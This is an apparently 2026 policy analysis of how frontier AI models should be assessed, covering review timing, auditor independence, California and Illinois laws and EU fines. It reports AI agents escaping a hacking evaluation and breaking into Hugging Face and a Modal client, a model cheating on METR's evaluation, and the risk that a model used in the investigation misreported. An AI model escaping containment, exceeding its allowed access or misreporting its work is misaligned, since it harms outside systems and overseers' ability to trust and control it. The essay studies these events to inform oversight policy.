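Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility on July 21 and said it had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards during the evaluation, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Reuters later reported that an agent had also compromised a client of Modal, another technology company.

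Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) names GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the models involved. OpenAI had released Sol to selected organizations on June 26, 15 days before the attack began, but the harm didn't come from a release. No customer had asked the agents to attack anyone, and OpenAI was running them without the safeguards that customers' versions had.

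This is strong evidence against relying on release alone to trigger assessment. If the American AI Security Act had been in force, the NSA would have finished assessing Sol before June 26, but it might not yet have received any unreleased model involved in the test. Developers would have to give the NSA information about their safety tests, so it might have noticed weak security in OpenAI's test environment. But its recommendations would be conditions for deployment, and OpenAI was not deploying anything.

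METR, an outside assessor, reported on June 26 that Sol had cheated. This warning gave OpenAI a reason to isolate Sol carefully in later tests, but no rule required OpenAI to act on it.

A yearly audit would have come months after the attack. An earlier audit could still have helped if it had examined how OpenAI contained its tests, but an auditor checking compliance would have done so only if the law required a particular standard of containment or OpenAI's framework promised one.

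Legislators' proposals vary in how well they fit the incident. In his office's *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), Rep. Gottheimer cites models from OpenAI and Anthropic that escaped their training environments as a reason for compulsory rules, but the review in his bill would come too late for such cases. Senator Warner introduced his pre-deployment testing bill the day OpenAI took responsibility. It would have helped only if "deployment" included a company's own experiments. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on July 23, fits better. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). But to intervene, the department would have had to learn of the three-day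 attack while it was going on.

The incident also complicates the case for more testing. The agents did the damage during an evaluation, and evaluators often need a version of a model without safeguards to find out what it can do. A law that requires more such tests will create more chances for an escape, so it should set rules for how companies, private assessors and the NSA isolate the models they test.

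### Internal deployment

A company's staff may use a model to write code, run experiments or help train its successor before anyone outside knows it exists. If the model sabotages that work or is stolen before release, an assessment scheduled for release will come too late. Requiring an assessment before internal deployment would cover these dangers.

Bills have long left out the period when a company uses a model internally before releasing it. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which never became law, would have created a federal office to review models for national security risks. Its definition of "deploy", in the text collected by AGORA, covers only access outside the developer's custody, so it excludes internal use. The June 2026 House draft would require a company's framework to cover decisions about both internal and external deployment, but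 the company would still write the framework.

A trigger tied to internal deployment could still have missed the Hugging Face attack. If "deployment" means that staff use a model for their work, a hacking test doesn't count as deployment, and companies usually test a model before they rely on it. A better trigger would be the first time a company runs a model with tools that could let it reach outside systems. Before that run, an assessor would check that the test environment was properly closed off. This check is a much smaller job than measuring everything the model can do, and a company could repeat it for each new environment.

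A requirement triggered by internal use is harder to enforce than one triggered by release because outsiders can't see when the trigger is met. They would need the company to tell them, or regular access to records of which models were running and who used them. Staff may also try several checkpoints in a week, so a law could limit the requirement to the first checkpoint that many employees can use, or the first that can change the company's own code.

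METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speedup to the use of AI, so making Anthropic's staff wait 30 days to use each new model would probably slow the company's research and delay the next model too. People who share Amodei's view that companies should slow down may welcome that, but a company that fears losing to a foreign competitor won't.

Interest in this trigger is growing because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out California's SB 53, lists it among the problems the state will still have to address. In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, which she introduced in July with Representative Jay Obernolte. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report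 that Lau and colleagues summarize. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1.

### Assessment throughout training and use

In a continuous assessment, outside assessors follow a model through training, internal use, release and later changes. METR does part of this for OpenAI by assessing the company's largest reinforcement learning run while it is under way. California is considering a proposal for oversight at every stage, and the federal Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would let NIST see how far AI systems are taking over the building of new models. Representative Pat Harrigan, one of the bill's sponsors, says in a statement from Representative Whitesides's office that NIST needs to "track these capabilities as they develop".

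An assessor already working inside the company can notice a change in the model without waiting for someone to decide whether it is substantial. At OpenAI in July, such an assessor could have seen the plan for the hacking test and asked how the company would contain it. The assessor would have needed access to that particular test and someone at OpenAI willing to listen. Access to the training run alone would have given the assessor no more warning of the attack than Hugging Face had.

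Observing AI development delays it only when somebody has the power to stop the work. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). The secretary could use this power at any stage, so it fits continuous assessment better than a yearly report. A regulator who hears about internal risks only every three months will rarely know when one is imminent.

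Continuous assessment costs the most and requires the most trust. An assessor who spends years alongside the same engineers may start to share their assumptions. Continuous assessment also has no natural point for a verdict, unlike a review before release, which ends with a decision about one version. A permanent observer can keep raising concerns that the company promises to address later. A statute could fix this by requiring a written opinion at certain points, such as before the first run with outside tools and before release.

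These arrangements can be combined without repeating the whole assessment each time. Calder's outside assessor could check the test environment before Heron's first run with tools, follow the model during training, and pass the results to the NSA when Heron was nearly ready. The agency would then spend its 30 days on questions that need classified knowledge. The yearly auditor would check whether Calder had called in the assessor when it should have. If a legislature can add only one requirement to the yearly audit, the July attack is a reason to choose the check on test environments, which is cheap and would take place before that kind of harm could occur.

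### Delay and defensive use

The most serious objection to review before release is that it also keeps useful models from people who need them. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital repair it. If criminals already have a similar tool, every week of review leaves the hospital at a disadvantage. Review also delays ordinary benefits such as better medical research, though these are harder to count.

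The delay is also long by the industry's standards. Only 60 days passed between the releases of Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which is as long as a full review would have taken.

Gottheimer replies in the New Jersey 101.5 report that the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", which states his aim but doesn't answer the objection.

A better reply is that defenders don't have to wait for the public release. Rep. Gottheimer argues in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that developers must share dangerous models with both the government and operators of critical infrastructure before release. He praises how companies handled Mythos but says "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm". The June executive order uses a similar sequence but makes it voluntary. The government's treatment of Anthropic that month shows that officials can treat defenders and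 the public separately, even in a hurry. Mills reports that on June 26 the Commerce Department let about 100 trusted companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed restricted until the end of the month. Those organizations had still lost access for two weeks, which a rule written in advance could have avoided.

A statute would have to allow this explicitly. If "release" includes giving a model to any customer, as it does under the three state laws, the hospital would also have to wait for the review. Early access also favors organizations that officials or companies already know. A large bank will probably be on the list, while a small water utility may have no one who can use the model.

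Another reply is that a steady delay moves releases without reducing their number. If every model came out 60 days later, customers would always be 60 days behind, but the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 would still be 60 days. The wait could be shorter if the NSA began with early checkpoints and used the final weeks to confirm that nothing important had changed. This reply holds only if companies keep developing at the same speed during a review. It also doesn't account for developers whom the law doesn't reach. A foreign company could release a comparable model during the 60 days, and criminals could use it while American defenders waited for Heron. The NSA should be able to end a review early in that case, because holding Heron back would no longer keep the ability away from anyone.

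## Deciding who may assess, who appoints them and who pays

The Illinois Act lets a company choose its own assessor, as most voluntary arrangements do. The company usually also pays the assessor, or supplies something the assessor needs as much as money. An assessor that wants more work therefore has a reason to please the company it is examining.

### The price of an unfavorable report

Suppose an auditing firm makes a profit of $200,000 a year from Calder and expects to keep the work for another five years. If Calder would drop the firm over an unfavorable report, writing one honestly would cost the firm $1 million. But if the firm softened the report and someone found out, it might lose other business worth $10 million. On these figures, the firm would come out ahead on average by softening the report whenever the chance of discovery is below 10%.

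Few auditors would make this calculation deliberately or hide a disaster. The pressure matters most in close judgments, such as whether a missed test counts as a "material" deviation or whether a weak result belongs in the summary.

The problem is worse in frontier AI because assessors have so few potential clients. An assessor that works only on frontier models may have half a dozen, so offending one could mean losing a sixth of its market, whereas an accounting firm with 500 clients can lose one with little effect.

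Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money to pay evaluators, so that no company pays its own. She sees a parallel in the bond-rating business, where, before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of bonds could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled funding.

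A pool would deal with the problem of fees, but assessors would still depend on companies for access. METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it accepts free use of their models and free computing credits. Yet METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", according to the nonprofit news organization CalMatters. METR can't test an unreleased model unless the company provides it, so a company that has never paid METR can still punish it by withholding access.

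### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR investigated what they had done. It had records of about 1,200 agents, which had exchanged more than 70,000 messages. At one minute per message, one person would need about 29 working weeks to read them all. METR had planned to take two days and took six, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026).

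METR managed this by having GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading. That used about $400,000 in OpenAI API credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, that amount would pay for a whole audit at AAL-1, their lowest assurance level.

OpenAI was therefore the subject of the investigation, provided most of its material support and made the tool used for the reading. A version of Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that the model had "lied or deliberately presented a misleading picture". Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report for METR, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was using flawed tools "to supplement completely inadequate human time".

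The free credits probably did the least damage, because METR used them up on the investigation and couldn't pay salaries with them. But whoever supplies the credits decides how much an investigator can read, so a company that wanted a shallow investigation could offer $40,000 in credits and still appear generous.

The choice of tool is more worrying, and harder to fix. METR could have used a competitor's model, but OpenAI would then have had to let its internal records pass through that competitor's systems. People could also check a random sample of Sol's work, which is a good way to catch careless reading but a poor way to catch deliberate misreporting of a few important agents. If Sol had misreported 5% of the 1,200 agents, someone who checked 60 at random would have had about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. If it had misreported only the three agents that mattered most, the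 same check would have had about a 14% chance.

METR also depended on OpenAI for the records, and independent funding would not have changed that. Readers know about most of these weaknesses because the investigators disclosed them. An Illinois auditor will have to disclose conflicts of interest in its report, but the Act doesn't say whether free credits count as a conflict.

### Two California laws

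On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about who may assess AI, but neither requires developers to hire an assessor. The text of SB 813, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), provides that nothing in it requires a company to engage an assessor or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or operating AI in California. AB 1405 regulates auditors but does not require developers to use them.

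SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency recognize expert assessors as independent verification organizations (IVOs). By January 1, 2028, the agency must set the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending or ending it. The agency does not have to designate any IVOs by then, contrary to The Next Web's report that the state must certify them by that date.

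An applicant must show its qualifications and list the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. When writing its criteria, the agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of the assessed company's control. Grounds for suspension include misleading the agency, keeping poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. The agency must also take advice from working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

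The assessed company may pay an IVO at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but Calder could still hire a different IVO next year. In the example, that threat is why an honest report would cost the assessor $1 million.

SB 813 requires each IVO to report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and on changes in its funding that affect its independence. The bill doesn't require the IVO to tell the state what it found at a company.

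Early versions of the bill gave developers a much stronger reason to take part. The Attorney General would have designated private bodies to certify models, and developers could have used certification as a defense against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. Legislators later weakened that defense to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Under the enacted law, an audit that followed a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

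Dropping the legal shield was sensible, because a company would have bought that protection from a certifier that wanted its business. But a developer now has little to gain from hiring an independent verification organization (IVO) beyond a better reputation and some help in court.

Virginia may have regulated who can audit AI before California did. LegiList's *HB 797* (2026) describes a Virginia framework for licensing independent verification organizations and lists it as enacted on April 8, five months before Newsom signed the California laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* credits California with being the first state to regulate who may audit AI.

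### The registry and its conduct rules

AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit". CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the definition as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law.

This leaves out most of the outside testing that companies now allow. Neither METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon nor SecureBio's virology testing was an audit of controls required by law. Both organizations could apparently continue this work in California without registering.

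Registering is mostly a matter of disclosure. An auditor supplies its qualifications, the standards it uses and a description of its procedures, and the agency publishes them with a statement that registration is not an endorsement. There is no entrance exam. Once registered, an auditor has to follow conduct rules, including these:

- It may not audit a company if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself.
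- It may not evaluate its own work, such as a monitoring system it designed for the company.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit.
- It may not assign anyone who held material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the company during the previous 12 months.

An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor can apply to Calder the day after signing the report, and may already have wanted a job there while writing it. But few people understand frontier models, and AI companies are obvious employers for them, so a long ban might have kept some of them out of auditing.

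The rule on business relationships could affect arrangements like Anthropic's billion-dollar partnership with Accenture. If Accenture wanted to do a covered audit of Anthropic in 2029, the agency might have to decide whether a joint investment on that scale goes beyond reasonable pay. Licensed accountants instead satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

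Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the audited company. The report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the access it had. This rule is useful, and the Illinois Act has no equally explicit one. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The auditor only has to keep it, with the supporting documents, for ten years.

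A dishonest auditor can lose its registration, after notice and a chance to correct the problem, and the agency can refer the case to the Attorney General. However, the act doesn't require the agency to recheck a sample of audits, so dishonesty will usually be discovered only if someone who knows about it complains. That could be one of the auditor's employees, whom the act protects from retaliation. An auditor tempted to soften a report could reasonably estimate the chance of being caught at well below 10%.

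The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of this limited scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The top of that range equals the yearly allocation of CAISI, the federal testing center.

On September 18, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of their deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq. The laws set latest dates for the agency's work, so the agency can finish early. But AB 1405 fixes the date when the ban on unregistered audits begins, and an executive order can't change that date. Illinois will have required audits for a full year when the ban begins.

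### What California's experts recommended

The September order also asked experts how to strengthen the state's AI laws. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists the proposals they had to consider. One would make frontier companies embed a designated IVO in their laboratories. Another would have the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments verified under standards that an IVO considers adequate.

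The second proposal has a serious weakness if companies choose their own IVO, because they would in effect also be choosing the standard they are held to. Marl, whose safety framework commits it to 20 questions, would look for an IVO that considered 20 questions adequate.

The experts' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18, and its proposal would avoid much of this problem. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California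 proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

The California proposal would give regulators a right to unredacted findings, which they lack under the Illinois audit clause and under voluntary arrangements like METR's with Anthropic. An official who doubted an assessor's conclusion could read the evidence behind it, while Calder could still keep its secrets from competitors. The state would need secure facilities and qualified readers to use that right.

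The state could also revoke the license of an IVO that lacked independence or expertise. SB 813 already provides for revoking an IVO's designation, but that is a weak penalty when no company has to hire an IVO. If assessment were compulsory, an assessor without a license could not do any of the required assessments.

The report makes only a tentative recommendation about who should choose the assessor. According to CalMatters, it asks the state to "consider" having officials assign evaluations, so that companies no longer hire their own auditors. This is the most weakly worded of the report's recommendations about assessors, though it would do the most to remove their incentive to please clients.

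The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing service. This implies that companies would keep paying for their own assessments. A 10% surcharge on a $1 million audit would cost Calder $100,000. If Calder could negotiate the audit's scope, it would have one more reason to buy a smaller audit. The state would be safer fixing the scope first or charging companies by revenue.

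None of these recommendations was law as of early December 2026. Legislators could introduce bills when they returned to Sacramento on December 7. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, so the assessor provisions may come later.

The European Union already has a body of assessors that companies don't choose. Its scientific panel, established on June 1, 2026, has 60 independent experts, with no more than three from any one country. According to The Next Web, the panel can activate the European Commission's powers to investigate by issuing an alert about a model that poses a specific risk across the EU. This arrangement doesn't settle who pays for the computing power an investigation needs.

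### An experiment with pollution auditors

Nobody has yet compared assigning assessors to AI companies with the usual arrangement, but researchers have done so with factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat already required many polluting plants to have yearly audits by auditors approved by the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

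The researchers randomly assigned about half of the experiment's 473 plants to new rules, while the rest stayed under the existing ones. Plants under the new rules no longer chose their auditors. The researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Technical staff also did back-checks, repeating the measurements at a random sample of plants soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors under the new rules could earn more by reporting accurately.

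Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles such as soot), but repeat measurements found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems also reported more accurately under the new rules, so the improvement was not simply a result of finding more honest auditors.

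Plants under the new rules then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the normal variation between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its severe penalties for them.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A legislature that adopted only central payment could not count on an 80% improvement.

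### From smokestacks to frontier models

Gujarat's old system required audits by government-approved auditors, and false reports were still routine. A state that combined Illinois's audit duty with California's list of recognized assessors would have much the same system. AI assessors may be more honest, since many are researchers who joined the field because they worry about AI's dangers. But a mandate would also attract firms without that motive, and companies like Marl could choose them.

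The new rules in Gujarat gave auditors less to lose from an unfavorable report and made a false one more likely to be discovered. When Calder can't choose its auditor, an unfavorable report no longer costs the audit firm $1 million in future profit. Back-checks raise the chance of discovery, perhaps to well above 10%. The same reasoning applies whatever the auditor is examining.

Back-checks depend on repeatable results: a second technician who samples the same chimney should get roughly the same reading. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon changed drastically depending on how METR counted cheating, so if a second assessor reached a different figure, the state couldn't conclude that the first had lied. Back-checks would work better for the factual questions in an audit, such as whether the tested model was the one on sale.

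The small number of frontier developers also makes random back-checks less effective. If a state audited six companies a year and gave each audit a one-in-five chance of a back-check, then in about a quarter of years it would back-check none of them. Auditors would soon learn that the threat was weak. The state could instead recheck a small, random part of every audit.

Random assignment also requires assessors who can replace each other. Any competent engineer can measure particulates, but SecureBio can't take over Apollo's work on scheming. A state could assign assessors at random within each specialty, but not where only one is qualified. There it could appoint that assessor for a fixed term that the company could not cut short. Displeasing Calder would then not affect the assessor's income until the term ended, and a rule against immediate reappointment could address the incentive to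 please Calder in the final year.

A back-check at Calder would also give a second outsider access to its files, which contain far more valuable secrets than a chimney test would reveal. The second assessor could work under the same security rules as the first, but the company would reasonably want few such visits.

If the state assigns assessors, officials gain the power to choose them, which companies now hold. An administration that disliked Calder could send it the harshest assessor on the list, or send a friend's company the most lenient. Assigning assessors by public lottery would make this much harder. Officials would still control who got onto the list, so an assessor that lost its license should be able to appeal to a court.

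### Whether there are enough assessors

Two technology trade associations, NetChoice and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, object that there are no standards for compulsory audits and no auditors qualified to do them. If they are right, a mandate would force companies to buy reports of little value from unqualified auditors.

Assessors are in short supply, at least for deep assessments. METR spent eleven weeks on its study of Anthropic. At that pace, one team working continuously could complete four studies a year, while six companies signed the White House accord. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Giving every signatory a team that size all year would take 36 specialists in one narrow subject. METR relied heavily on an AI model in the Hugging Face investigation, which suggests that there is little spare capacity for emergencies.

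Assessors also need a wider range of skills than any small nonprofit has. In their guidelines, Matt O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology mention privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, and also recommend examining the incentives inside companies.

Voluntary work may further shrink the supply of independent assessors. Under a rule like California's, the more a specialist helped a company improve its safety, the fewer of that company's safety controls it could audit. Goodfire's work at OpenAI, for example, is mainly for the company's own researchers. If OpenAI built a safety control on that work, such a rule would stop Goodfire from auditing the control.

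The objection is much weaker against a narrow audit. Illinois requires one compliance audit a year for each large frontier developer, and there are only a handful of them. An accounting firm could supply most of the staff, who already know how to check records and internal controls, and could contract specialists in frontier safety, as the Act allows. The time before the audit duty starts seems enough to prepare for a few audits of this kind.

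Waiting for enough assessors before requiring assessments might not work either, because auditing firms have little reason to train staff for a service that nobody has to buy, especially with so few potential customers. A legislature can instead announce a start date, begin with the narrow audit, and require deeper assessments once enough assessors have qualified.

### Standards for the assessors

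The trade associations are also partly right about standards. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow widely recognized industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which implies that some are missing.

Evaluators have made the most progress on standards for their own working conditions, such as the voluntary standard AEF-1. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluation. Jefferson Public Radio reports that they want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. They also want companies to give several groups the same access that the companies' own safety staff have.

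A legislature could write most of these conditions into law now. An auditor could determine whether Calder edited a report or gave one group less access than another. Using several groups would make it harder for a company to benefit from one timid assessor, though it would put more strain on a small workforce.

Standards for testing the models themselves are much less developed. An agreement on editorial control doesn't specify how many virology questions are enough, or what score should cause concern. SB 813's working groups could draft such standards, but their members will include engineers from the AI companies, who have an interest in standards that their employers can already meet. The groups will also include safety experts, and the agency makes the final decision.

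Evaluators could write the standards for access and time, since they know best what they need. The legislature, or an agency that answers to it, should decide how much danger the public should accept. If the state leaves that decision to assessors, it should at least not let companies choose their own assessors.

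## Deciding what follows from a bad result

An assessor's finding protects nobody until someone acts on it, however independent the assessor is. Suppose Calder promises in its framework that Heron will refuse at least 90% of high-risk biology prompts before release. In 2028, an Illinois auditor finds from the test records that Heron refused only 66% and that Calder released it anyway.

### The path of the finding

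Calder receives the report first and chooses what to redact before the public and state officials see it. It could remove the 66% figure on public safety grounds, arguing that the figure would encourage criminals to try Heron. The officials would then learn that a safeguard had missed its target, but not by how much. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General see the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*.

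Illinois doesn't require Calder to follow the auditor's recommendations, but the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million because Calder has broken its own framework. Calder can avoid a second violation by improving the filter, or by publishing a revised framework that lowers its promise to 60% and gives its reasons. The audit clause doesn't take Heron off the market in the meantime. Under the American AI Security Act, by contrast, Calder would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release.

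A person harmed by Heron could not sue under the Illinois Act, but might be able to bring an ordinary negligence claim. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may become evidence in lawsuits and investigations, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers confidential. This is normal advice, but companies may respond by conducting potentially embarrassing internal tests through their lawyers. A legislature could prevent that by stating that privilege never excuses a company from showing the auditor its test results.

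Officials can also sue without an audit. In November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by testing models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan*. An independent report on how OpenAI isolated its tests would have been useful to both sides.

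### When the assessor misses the fault

Now suppose the auditor overlooked the 66% result and reported that Calder had substantially complied. Calder has little reason to sue over a report that was too favorable, and outsiders may find it hard to. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender who had relied on accountants' work could not hold them liable for ordinary carelessness, because such liability could have no limit. Other states have since adopted different rules, and courts have not yet decided how any of these rules apply to AI auditors.

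California's new law creates a registry from which the state can remove a dishonest auditor. The Illinois audit clause creates no such registry, so Calder could hire the same firm again the following year.

A regulator should judge an assessor on whether it ran the tests it described, followed its own method and disclosed what it had not examined, rather than punish it for every missed fault. If a careful test finds a certain weakness 80% of the time, a competent assessor will still miss it one time in five. Assessors that could lose their license over a single miss would leave the field or report every oddity as a danger. But an assessor that invented results should lose its license even if the model turned out to be safe.

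### What the law punishes

A law can punish a company for not having an audit, for a violation that the audit exposes, or for offering a dangerous model. These are separate decisions, and the existing laws make them differently:

| Law | Not having an audit | Breaking the law or one's own framework | Offering a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Punishable from 2028 | Punishable | Not punishable in itself |
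| New York and California | No audit required | Punishable | Not punishable in itself |
| EU AI Act | No yearly audit required, but refusing the European Commission access to a model is punishable | Punishable for violations of the Act | Punishable if the company failed in its duty to reduce serious risks |

Skipping an audit is easy to prove because there is no report. But the penalty needs to be larger than what the company saves. If Calder's audit would cost $1 million, the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation is no more than the cost of complying. Calder would also avoid creating a document that the Attorney General or an injured customer could use against it. Skipping the audit would make Calder look bad, and skipping a second one could bring a $3 million penalty, but a penalty that grew every week until the auditor started work would be a more reliable deterrent.

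Penalties for breaking a framework hardly affect Marl, because it promised so little. Punishing companies for dangerous models would affect it, but somebody would have to define "dangerous" in terms a court could apply. If the law punished only dangers that Marl knew about, it could also discourage the company from looking for problems. A legislature could reduce this effect by making companies liable for dangers that a reasonable test would have found, and by lowering the penalty for a company that found a fault itself, reported it and fixed it quickly.

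### The European Commission's powers

The EU has already given a regulator power over the models themselves. Its AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning risk of large-scale harm. These duties include testing the model, reducing its serious risks, protecting it from theft and reporting serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Tarn, the small company that used 4 × 10^25 operations to match Heron at virology, would have these duties if it offered its model in the EU, unless it rebutted the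 presumption.

Suppose the Commission's AI Office suspects that Heron's biology filter is weak. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can ask Calder for documents and test results. If these are not enough to judge whether Calder complied, Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate Heron itself. It can also evaluate Heron to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to Heron, including its source code, through an API or by other means. Calder risks a fine if it refuses.

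If the evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern, Article 93 lets the Commission require Calder to reduce the risk. The Commission can also require Calder to restrict Heron's availability, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. If Calder offers its own remedy during discussions, the Commission can make the offer binding, so that Calder can't quietly drop it the way companies have dropped some voluntary promises.

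The Commission can fine Calder for intentionally or negligently violating the Act, giving misleading information, refusing access to the model or ignoring a required measure. The maximum fine is 3% of Calder's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must consider how serious the violation was and how long it lasted, and must let Calder respond to its preliminary findings. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

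Calder could also dispute what its duties are. The Commission has published guidelines and approved a code of practice, but neither binds companies or courts, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains. The Commission has said it will base its enforcement on its guidelines, so a company that disagrees with them may have to risk a fine to get a court to rule on the question.

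As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced a fine or market restriction under these powers. It may have privately requested information or started discussions. Companies have faced these powers for four months, but outsiders have little evidence of how the Commission will use them.

### What the fines would cost

Sedge and Holm are invented companies with revenues of just over $500 million and $40 billion. For each, the table compares the $3 million maximum penalty for a repeat violation in Illinois and New York with the EU maximum. Sedge's EU maximum is €15 million (about $17 million at an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro) because that is more than 3% of its revenue.

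| | Sedge | Holm |
|---|---|---|
| $3 million as a share of yearly revenue | 0.6% | 0.0075% |
| Time needed to earn $3 million in revenue | About 2 days | About 39 minutes |
| Maximum EU fine | About $17 million | $1.2 billion |
| EU maximum as a multiple of $3 million | About 6 | 400 |

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it gains more than the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. Suppose Sedge and Holm could each save $1 million by skipping a required test. A $3 million fine would deter either company if the chance of paying it were above one in three. Under the EU's maximum fine, a 6% chance would deter Sedge and a chance of less than 0.1% would deter Holm.

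The difference is greater when the violation is worth more. If fixing a fault would cause a release delay that cost each company 1% of its yearly revenue, Sedge would gain $5 million by ignoring the fault and Holm would gain $400 million. A $3 million penalty would not deter either company, even if it were certain to pay. The EU maximum would deter Sedge if the chance of paying were above about 29%, and Holm if it were above 33%.

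These figures use the maximum fines, and a regulator may impose far less. They also treat each case as one violation, though a company might commit several. Holm would need 400 violations at the $3 million maximum to owe as much as one maximum EU fine. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that California has no higher maximum for repeat violations, so Holm would need 1,200 violations there, at $1 million each.

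Fines are also only part of what a company could lose. If an unfavorable report raised Holm's chance of losing a $1 billion lawsuit by one percentage point, that alone would cost it $10 million on average. Losing a few large customers could cost more. If regulators took a model off the market for 18 days, as happened to Anthropic's models in June, and that model brought in half of Holm's revenue, Holm could lose almost $1 billion in sales. It might win back only some of those customers afterward.

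Reputational damage deters a company most when customers can read the finding and switch to another provider. A redacted report that omits the 66% figure gives them little reason to leave. A percentage fine is a more reliable deterrent for a company of Holm's size, and a fixed minimum is useful for one of Sedge's size. The EU minimum could be severe for Tarn, since €15 million is more than half of its $30 million in revenue. Tarn's main protection is the Commission's duty to keep fines proportionate.

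### Audits under the Digital Services Act

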